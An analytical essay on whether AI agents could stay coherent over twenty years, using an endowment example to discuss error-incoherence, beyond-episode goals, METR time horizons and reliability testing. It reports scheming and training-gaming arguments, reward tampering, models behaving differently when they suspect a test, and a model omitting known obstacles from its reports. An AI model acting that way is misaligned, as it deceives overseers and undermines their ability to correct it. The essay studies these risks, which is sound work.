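Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

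Suppose the right payout for the endowment this year is $100,000, and the charity runs the same annual review four times with each of four agents:

| Payouts in four runs (thousands of dollars) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

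Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

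Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging many answers reduced it much more, because the variance of an average of E independent answers is 1/E of the variance of a single answer. An endowment agent could average several answers before making a payment, but it can't average over payments it has already made.

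Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with up to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

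### Two critiques of the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic objected that this is not what people mean by incoherence. The last agent in the table is never more than $1,000 out but gets the worst possible score because its tiny errors are in both directions. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. The critic also thought the evidence on model size was mixed at best, and that the experiments couldn't support conclusions about superintelligent systems. One commenter added that many games require a good player to randomise, so the measure could count excellent play as incoherent.

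In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points, conceding that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Revised versions of the paper and its summary now use "error-incoherence", but they still suggest that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

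Another critic questioned whether the experiments separate length from difficulty. They compare attempts at the same question to hold difficulty constant, but a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. In programming tasks, incoherence may also be the cause of longer attempts rather than the result, since an agent that has lost track of its task will probably take more actions.

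For the endowment, the more serious problem is that the measure compares separate runs, while the charity has only one. Suppose an agent picks an investment strategy almost at random in year one and then follows it faithfully for twenty years. Its portfolio would vary widely between runs, so it would score as highly incoherent. An agent that neglected scholarships from year seven onwards in every run would score as coherent, because the measure would count its drift as bias. The Hot Mess results are therefore evidence about how predictable an agent is, but have little bearing on whether it keeps its goal.

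The trading studies are more direct evidence on this, and they don't support waiting for better models either. The newer models resisted pressure much better than the older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a change of goal less reliably than the much smaller GPT-5-mini. Developers' training methods may explain more of this than capability does. Some commenters on the critique found the question odd, because AI companies are working hard to make models coherent over long tasks and don't expect coherence to come from size alone.

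### What a perfect record over 30 quarters is worth

If an agent has gone n quarters without drifting, its true risk of drifting could still be as high as about 3/n per quarter (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Sonnet's 240 runs each covered ten quarters after the change of goal, or 2,400 in total, so its risk of buying the wrong stocks could be up to 0.125% per quarter, or about 10% over the 80 quarters of a twenty-year endowment. The newer models that resisted pressure did so for ten runs of 30 quarters each, so their risk could be up to 1% per quarter, or 55% over twenty years.

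These limits are optimistic because they are calculated as if every quarter were a separate trial with the same risk. Quarters within one run share a history, and real years differ from one another more than simulated ones do. The trading agents also had their instructions in view throughout, so they never risked losing a rule in compaction.

Short tests are much better at ruling agents out than at ruling them in. If a model loses its goal after 16 simulated quarters, as GPT-4o mini did, the charity has good reason not to give it the endowment.

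Passing these tests means less, partly because the right answer in the simulations was nearly always clear. Every stock served either profit or low emissions, and the agent had been told which to pursue. In a long slump, the endowment agent can't both pay for scholarships and keep the capital ahead of inflation, and its instructions don't specify which takes priority. It might protect the scholarships in the first slump and the capital in the next, with a sensible explanation each time. The trustees would then have to decide whether its goal had changed or only its judgment.

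## Would an agent trained on short tasks pursue goals that lie decades away?

An agent can work for twenty years without aiming at anything twenty years away. Suppose developers train a model to collect coins in a simulated world. Each game lasts 1,000 steps, or ten minutes, and the score is the number of coins the model holds at the end, usually about 100. Somebody then leaves the model running in a world where the game never ends and where it can also spend 200 steps building a mint, which starts producing coins 5,000 steps later.

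Several goals would have earned the same score in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards:

| Goal the model learned | Behaviour when left running |
|---|---|
| Pick up the nearest coin | Collects coins for twenty years and never builds a mint |
| Hold as many coins as possible at step 1,000 | Has no reason to do anything after step 1,000 |
| Get as many coins as possible in the next 1,000 steps | Collects coins for twenty years and never builds a mint |
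| Get as many coins as possible over all time | Builds mints |

A model can also have a distant goal without being able to act for long. A model whose goal is to have coins in year twenty might build a mint in its first 200 steps and then get stuck in a corner permanently, but the mint would still produce coins.

### What training responds to

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks when a model would learn a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the period in which outcomes affect training. In the coin game, that period is ten minutes. Nothing that happens after step 1,000 can change the score, so training would never correct a model that ignored what came later.

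His main reason to expect such goals anyway is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal "solve the problem", which doesn't expire after five minutes. But training works against a long-range goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's score. If the training games included mints, a model that built one would spend 200 of its 1,000 steps on it and finish with about 80 coins instead of 100, so training would make building less likely. Without mints, models with short-range and long-range goals would score the same.

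Developers could therefore put mints in the training games. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of training if it happens before the model understands that it is being trained. Once it understands this, a model might leave the mint alone because of what it expects training to do, so its choice would be weaker evidence of its goal. Even before then, the model might learn only to avoid mints, and still plant an orchard of coin trees if it found seeds.

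Developers can also be wrong about how long a period training optimizes over. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could either take one point for itself each day or give ten points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, taking the point always gives the higher score for that day, and a simple algorithm in the same family as REINFORCE learned to take it. But Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes learned to give on almost 90% of days. An agent that usually gives has usually also received ten points from the day before, so its average reward on days when it gives is high. Splitting a long job into one-day episodes therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns to pursue only that day's reward.

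### A thousand steps can last ten minutes or five years

The coin model may never have learned anything about minutes. Carlsmith points out that a model in training could measure time in simulated steps, words read and written, or the number of clicks it has left. None of these has a fixed relation to calendar time, because developers can pause a simulator or speed it up, and a user may take a week to answer a message.

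Suppose the model learned to get as many coins as possible in the next 1,000 steps, and the charity from our first example then uses it to manage the endowment. With 50 actions at each quarterly review, 1,000 steps take five years. The goal has not changed, but it now extends about 260,000 times as far into the future as in training. On a fast trading system, the same 1,000 steps might take one second.

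Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if something limits its reach in calendar time. In the endowment case, the uncertainty also means a model could plan years ahead without having learned any special concern for the distant future. But if it planned only five years ahead, it would still ignore year twenty until year fifteen.

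### Waiting for results, or judging them early

Developers could make each coin game last a month, so that training penalised a model for ignoring consequences a month away. Training still wouldn't respond to anything that happened in year twenty, so the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies to month-long games as much as to ten-minute ones. But Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about later consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model that cares about the next month is more likely than one that cares about the next five minutes to come to care about the indefinite future.

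Training episodes are probably still short. In an interview published in June 2026, Rohin Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning "over a week at most", and that he expected models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-range goals. Twenty years is about 1,040 times as long as a week. OpenAI wrote the following month that its long-running models may act for days or even weeks, but that is how long they run in use, which can be much longer than their training episodes.

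Developers could keep the ten-minute game and reward individual steps instead of waiting, with a grader giving 50 points for a finished mint. Carlsmith describes a company that wants an AI to maximise the company's profit over the next year and rewards actions that look likely to be profitable.

The model might then learn to aim at profit a year ahead, or to do whatever impresses the grader. If it learns the long-range goal, the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the goal reaches. The grader's forecasts matter more, and they are imprecise. A grader may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people. Training would then equally reward a model that cares about the harm and one that doesn't. So this method is the most direct way to train a model to aim decades ahead, but it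 gives developers little control over what the model aims at.

### Where would the first distant goal come from?

In his reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano described how a long-range aim could develop even if developers wanted only good short-term results. (This is separate from his list of ways that planning skill might extend from 100 days to 10,000.)

Developers' own corrections could give an agent trained on short tasks longer-term goals, because each penalty for short-term tampering favours a model that looks further ahead. Suppose the coin model learns to tamper with the counter instead of collecting coins. The developers notice the next day, take the points away, and train on the corrected score. The model now does best by producing results that still look good a day later. If the developers discover another problem only after a month and correct for that too, the model does best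 by producing results that still look good after a month.

These corrections lengthen the period that training responds to, so the resulting aim may not be a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense. They also stop when training ends, so the aim would reach decades ahead only if the model generalised from "results that still look good next month" to results that look good indefinitely.

Christiano's other route starts with a model that already has a long-range goal, such as getting as many coins as possible by 2046. If the model understands that training could change this goal, it has a reason to score well now to preserve it. Many different long-range goals would give it that reason, whereas few short-range goals lead to high scores in every game. Training that selects only for high scores might therefore produce either kind of goal, and Christiano considered which one it would produce a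 messy empirical question. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation would perform well in training largely as a way for AI systems to gain power later. That estimate assumes ordinary training methods applied to varied, long, real-world tasks.

In his exchange with Kosoy, Barak responded to this kind of argument by asking how an AI fine-tuned on short tasks would have got its long-term goals in the first place. Christiano's second route doesn't answer this, because it takes the first distant goal as given.

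An agent trained on short tasks might plan decades ahead because its goal never had a time limit. Or it might reflect on a jumble of habits and impulses and decide that it wants coins for all time. Some people have adopted very long-term aims after thinking about moral philosophy. But Carlsmith notes that other thoughtful people still choose short-term ones, and he worries that AI safety researchers who care about the far future may too readily assume that any rational agent would care about it too.

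Training might also lengthen a goal because models with longer goals score better. Carlsmith doubts this would be easy. Training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which generally has to improve the score, and extending the coin goal from ten minutes to eleven probably wouldn't. He compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the connections in his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future instead. Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because a model has so many parameters that intuitions about which small changes are possible are unreliable.

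### Does persistence need a distant aim?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that success at hard, long tasks goes together with behaviour that looks like wanting. Unexpected events keep disrupting plans, and an agent can't prepare for all of them beforehand. Even if each of the endowment's 80 quarterly reviews had only two possible outcomes, a complete plan would need 2⁸⁰ branches, or about 10²⁴. The agent therefore has to work out its responses as it goes, and it will reach its target only if it resumes pursuing that target after each setback. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings.

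He adds that the target may differ from the one developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans wanted good food and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. An AI could similarly become very good at overcoming obstacles while pursuing something that only partly overlapped with its training task.

Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. If asked about Y instead, it will use the same skill. Language-model agents already find ways around obstacles when prompted to, and their owner can change what they pursue by changing the prompt. Christiano thought it would be worrying if a model had preferences of its own that the prompt didn't control.

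Another participant in the discussion described how such a system might handle a six-month project. A person would rate each hour of the agent's work by how much it seems to help the project. The model would then be more likely to aim for a good rating than for the result in month six, but the system as a whole could still finish the project. A defender of Soares replied that this system does have wants, which are visible and easy to change but may become harder to see as developers do more reinforcement learning.

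Much of this disagreement is about where the persistence comes from. A harness could restart the coin model every 1,000 steps with the instruction to collect coins, and the whole system would keep collecting them for twenty years without any session needing an aim more than 1,000 steps away. So even if Soares is right that long tasks require persistence, it doesn't follow that they require a distant goal inside the model. The endowment agent could get its twenty-year purpose from the trustees' page of instructions, which the harness shows it at every review.

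### Reward for every copy

Some models might aim at reward itself rather than at coins. A later analysis of such reward-seekers discusses whether they would care only about reward in the current episode or also about reward in other episodes. Such a model would have a beyond-episode goal if it thought of itself as including every copy that runs on the same weights, which it might do because the text it learned from usually treats an AI model as one individual.

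Training would discourage models from caring about more than the current episode if episodes affect each other. If several copies work on the same program and each gets its own score, a copy that neglects its part to help another will lose points. The analysis tentatively gives a 55% chance that reward-seekers in the near future will care only about the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that they will have a wider goal and act to protect it from being changed by training, and a 20% chance that they will have a wider goal but not act to protect it.

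Even the wider goal need not extend far into the future. A coin model whose goal covers all its copies may have a goal about 10,000 games this afternoon and nothing next year. The 45% is therefore an estimate of how often the goal extends beyond one episode, and is only weak evidence of how often it would reach decades ahead. The two kinds of reward-seeker are also so similar that one could turn into the other during use, which would be another form of goal drift.

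### Surviving the next model

A model with a goal twenty years away is unlikely to still be in use by then. Carlsmith points out that keeping a goal through one round of training may be useless if only a later model will be able to achieve it. That later model would also need to have the goal, perhaps because similar training tends to produce similar goals, or because the earlier model influenced how developers trained its successors.

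If the endowment used 11 to 15 models in turn, it would replace its model 10 to 14 times. If a goal in the weights had an 80% chance of reappearing after each replacement, it would have an 11% chance of surviving 10 replacements and a 4% chance of surviving 14. A goal that must last twenty years is therefore more likely to survive in the trustees' page of instructions than in any model.

Whether an agent would pursue goals decades away also depends on its patience. Carlsmith imagines a model trained on ten-minute episodes that cares about coins only over the next six months. It would have no reason to prepare for an opportunity that comes after a year. He doesn't think researchers should assume that a model whose goals extend beyond the episode will care equally about all future times.

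### How far ahead do models' preferences reach?

Researchers have measured models' time preferences mostly by asking them about money. In *EconEvals* (2025), 16 models chose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after a month, six months, a year or five years. The annual interest rate that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those rates held for twenty years, $100 at the end would be worth about $47 today at GPT-5 mini's rate and $10 at Sonnet's. Newer models tended to choose more consistently, and naming the user made almost no difference.

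The value an agent places on rewards decades away also depends on the shape of its discount curve. *EconEvals* fitted one constant rate to each model, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices better. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value after a delay of t, where k sets how steeply the value falls. A reward that loses half its value in five years keeps 20% after twenty years on this curve, compared with 6% at a constant rate. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, although the main analysis left out models whose choices formed no consistent curve.

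*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a discount rate, k, below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. If delays are measured in days, a reward 180 days away would keep more than half its value for the models and about 30% for people. But the models' discounting was unstable across contexts.

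The same researchers tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In the critical cases, the deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Leading commercial models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The small Qwen3 model that the researchers studied most closely chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on which option was presented first, so these answers showed no sign of a distant goal.

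Other results make it doubtful that models have stable time preferences. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show the expected pattern of being more willing to wait when the premium was larger and less willing when the delay was longer. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) tested whether prompts could make models more or less focused on the future. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini came close to adjusting correctly, and GPT-4o discounted the future more steeply when told to focus on it. These results somewhat weaken Christiano's objection to Soares, because a prompt can state a distant aim without making the model give the distant future the right weight.

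All of these tests concern choices about money over at most ten years. A model that recommends waiting ten years for $500,000 may just be giving sensible financial advice, as a pension adviser can do without caring what happens to the client in retirement. The coin game with a mint would be stronger evidence, because a model that builds the mint gives up part of its own score for coins that arrive after scoring ends.

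## How could coherence over decades be tested in less time?

A charity that wanted to watch an agent manage an endowment for twenty years before hiring it would have to wait until 2046. To decide sooner, it would need evidence from shorter periods. The best-known such evidence is METR's time horizon, which has grown so fast that a simple extrapolation reaches twenty years of work by the early 2030s.

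METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. For most tasks, METR sets the length by paying skilled people to attempt the task and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

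An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, a 50% success rate over twenty years could mean that the agent consistently succeeds with half of all endowments and consistently fails with the others.

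When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that by early 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

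METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the work-week estimate, about 40 hours, is proportionally as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 220 hours.

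### Extending the trend to twenty years

Twenty years of full-time work is about 40,000 hours, which is 2,500 times as long as 16 hours, or 11.3 doublings. Starting from May 2026, that would take 3.8 years at one doubling every four months, ending in early 2030, or 6.6 years at one every seven months, ending in late 2032. Starting instead from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the trend would reach 40,000 hours in late 2029.

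Errors in the current horizon hardly affect these dates. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error that large would move the date by five months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

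The dates depend much more on whether the trend continues. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Faisal relays the same doubling time for November, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

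Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be a similar flat stretch, or a very steep one, somewhere between a week and twenty years. METR couldn't have found it with the tasks it used before the November update, because none was longer than 30 hours.

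### What a horizon of 40,000 hours would leave open

Even if the trend continued, an agent with a 40,000-hour horizon might never have run for long. METR measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked day and night at ten times a person's speed would finish 40,000 hours of human work in less than six months.

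Running the endowment may not count as a long task. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the charity's work is also a series of separate short tasks. The part that spans years is remembering in year eight what a donor wrote in year three, which adds hardly anything to the hours a skilled person would need.

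The tasks are also mostly software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, including that every task can be scored automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, and a single mistake is severely penalized in very few. He concludes that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, given the similar growth in other areas, but the list describes much of what makes managing an endowment hard.

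The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

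In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to argue that progress on real work is much slower than METR's trend suggests. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 and 41 times those figures, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task and take longer than an expert would, perhaps up to ten times as long.

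How fast progress looks depends on the success rate required. A rough logistic fit to OpenAI's four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which is one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which is one doubling every 19 months. If both trends continued, the horizon would reach 40,000 hours in about six years at 50% success and 27 years at 80%. Four figures are far too few to support either date, but a charity should care more about the 80% trend, since it wouldn't hire an agent that fails half the time.

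METR has also measured how well agents use larger budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, spending up to $10,000 per run. Each 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 when people do the work, so they would achieve about 4% with that budget. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5%. Agents tend to be cheaper than people for small improvements but fall behind on larger ones, which might mean that they lose coherence in longer projects or that they run out of good ideas.

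### A thousand agents for a month

Instead of extending a trend, the charity could run many copies of an agent and count the failures. Suppose it wants to show that at least half of all such agents would last twenty years. If the hazard rate is constant, exactly half last that long when the rate is ln 2 / 20, or about 3.5% a year. The chance of seeing no failures in N agent-years is then

e^(−0.0347 N)

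This falls to 5% when N is about 86. So if 86 agent-years pass without a failure, the charity can be 95% confident that at least half of the agents would last. It could get 86 agent-years by running 1,000 copies for 32 days. If one copy failed, the charity would need 137 agent-years in total, which would take the 1,000 copies 50 days.

Stricter standards take longer to meet. To show that 90% of agents would last twenty years, the charity would need about 570 agent-years without a failure, or 1,000 copies running for seven months. To show that 99% would, it would need nearly 6,000 agent-years, which would take the same 1,000 copies six years.

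This calculation assumes that a month-old agent is as likely to fail as a nineteen-year-old one. The table shows what happens to the 32-day test when that assumption is wrong. The number k in the Weibull formula controls how the hazard rate changes with age.

| Hazard rate | Agents that would last twenty years | Failures expected among 1,000 copies in 32 days | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
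| Constant | 50% | 3 | 5% |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 50% | 26 | Practically zero |
| Rising (k = 2, half fail within five years) | 0.002% | 0.2 | 81% |

If the hazard rate falls over time, the test rejects agents that meet the charity's standard, because most of their failures come early. If the rate rises, agents usually pass the test even though almost all of them will fail before year twenty.

Some hazards will probably rise as an agent runs longer. An agent's files are short and recent after 32 days, but after fifteen years they may contain three versions of the same policy, instructions for a bank that no longer exists, and summaries of summaries. The world will also differ more from what the model learned in training.

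A thousand copies that run during the same month also experience only one month of history. If a certain kind of market crash has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of one during the test is less than 0.2%. Over 86 separate years, the chance would be about 82%. If the crash does happen during the test, all the copies may make the same mistake, since they run on the same model.

### Making a young agent face an old agent's problems

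In a simulation, the charity could run for the full twenty years in about eleven hours. Five complete runs without a failure would be enough, because agents with only a 50% chance of lasting twenty years would pass all five about 3% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on how the hazard rate changes.

A test in simulated time can check an agent's memory, whether it keeps its goal, and how it recovers from errors, all at once. Vending-Bench and YC-Bench have done this for a simulated year, and CEO-Bench for 500 simulated days. But a simulation would cover only the changes that its programmers thought of.

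The agent's memory could also be aged artificially. The charity could give a new agent fifteen years of letters, accounts and old policies, including the donor's condition about nursing students, then ask it to award this year's scholarships. This mainly checks memory. *Governance Decay* did something similar on a small scale by compacting an agent's history up to four times and then asking it to break a rule.

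Aged files would also improve the test with 1,000 copies. The charity could give 50 copies the files of a one-year-old agent, 50 the files of a two-year-old, and so on up to twenty years. If old files caused the failures, the agents in the last row of the table would produce almost 50 failures in 32 days instead of 0.2. The files would have to be realistic, though, and records that a program generates in an afternoon are probably tidier than those an agent accumulates over years of interruptions. Saving an agent's files at the end of each simulated year would give messier records.

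Replacing the model halfway through a job tests whether memory and the goal carry over to the new model. If the first model had already gone wrong, it also tests whether the new one can recover. Menon and colleagues had newer models continue the work of a model that had drifted while managing a fund. In *Governance Decay*, models continued from one another's summaries.

The endowment might need 14 handovers from one model to the next over twenty years. For an even chance that all of them succeed, each must succeed with a probability of about 95%. The charity could show this with 95% confidence by running 61 test handovers without a failure, and each might take only a few hours. But it can only test models that exist now, and the last few handovers would involve models from the 2040s.

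The charity can test recovery directly by planting an error early in the records. It might put an overgenerous payout rule in the plan for year one, have 14 later plans cite it, and include market returns that show the rule is wrong. It could vary the strength of this evidence to find out how much an agent needs before it questions the rule. Some records should contain an unusual but correct rule, because an agent that rewrites every old policy would also catch the planted error.

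Sinha and colleagues planted errors by filling a model's history with wrong sums. Recovering from a bad payout rule is harder than recovering from wrong sums, because the agent also has to deal with the rule's existing effects on the fund.

### Is it the model or the harness?

An agent may pass these tests because of the software around the model, called the harness. Chen and colleagues say that measuring how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness is an open problem. For each new model, METR tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks and chooses one before the main test, so the published horizon measures the model and harness together. METR (2026) reports that when it changed both its tasks and its testing software in January 2026, most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. But those intervals were wide enough to hide a large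 effect.

The obvious method is to run several models in several harnesses. Suppose the charity tries two of each and gets these success rates over twenty simulated years (the numbers are made up):

| | Simple harness | Harness with protected rules and regular audits |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 75% |

The better harness adds 60 percentage points for model A but only 25 for model B. The better model adds 40 points in the simple harness but only five in the better one, so no single percentage describes the model's contribution. The right-hand column, which shows results in the better harness, is more useful to the charity because it needs an agent that works, whether the model or the harness is responsible. For anyone asking whether coherence emerges from training on short tasks, the left-hand column is more useful, because engineers deliberately designed the better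 harness's audits and protected rules.

The same experiment can remove parts of a harness one at a time. If success falls from 75% to 50% without the protected rules, model B wasn't reliably keeping those rules by itself. This method can mislead when two parts do the same job, because the agent may succeed with one missing but fail with both missing.

Chen and colleagues also warn that developers may train and evaluate agents with signals that share the same assumptions about progress. For example, if similar graders reward neat annual plans in both training and the final test, the agent will appear to improve even if its plans have stopped helping students.

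### Would an agent behave the same outside the test?

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, later versions will always know when they are being tested. OpenAI's finding doesn't establish that, but a test that simulates twenty years would be unusually easy to recognise. A simulated bank might answer every email within a second, and fifteen years of files might all have the same creation date.

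A model's recognising that it is being tested affects some results more than others. A pass on a memory test is good evidence of ability, because a model can't find the donor's condition in its files just by trying to behave well. A pass on a goal test is weaker evidence, because an agent that would give in to a persistent applicant in real life might refuse when it suspects that researchers are watching. Suspecting a test can also lower a score, as may have happened when Claude Fable 5.2 suspected one and ordered too little stock for its vending machine.

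The reliability test also takes much longer if the agent can recognise it. If an agent recognises the test in 90% of its runs and never fails in those, only the other 10% show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, so the charity would need about 860 agent-years instead of 86, or 1,000 copies running for more than ten months. The charity couldn't pick out the useful runs by reading the model's reasoning, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

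The charity could make tests harder to recognise by putting them inside real work. Each year, an auditor could add a fictitious applicant who asks for the nursing money but studies engineering, and cancel the payment if the agent approves it. The auditor shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of the year, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This kind of test would come too late to help the charity choose an agent, but a test in year fifteen would be run on an agent with fifteen years of real files.
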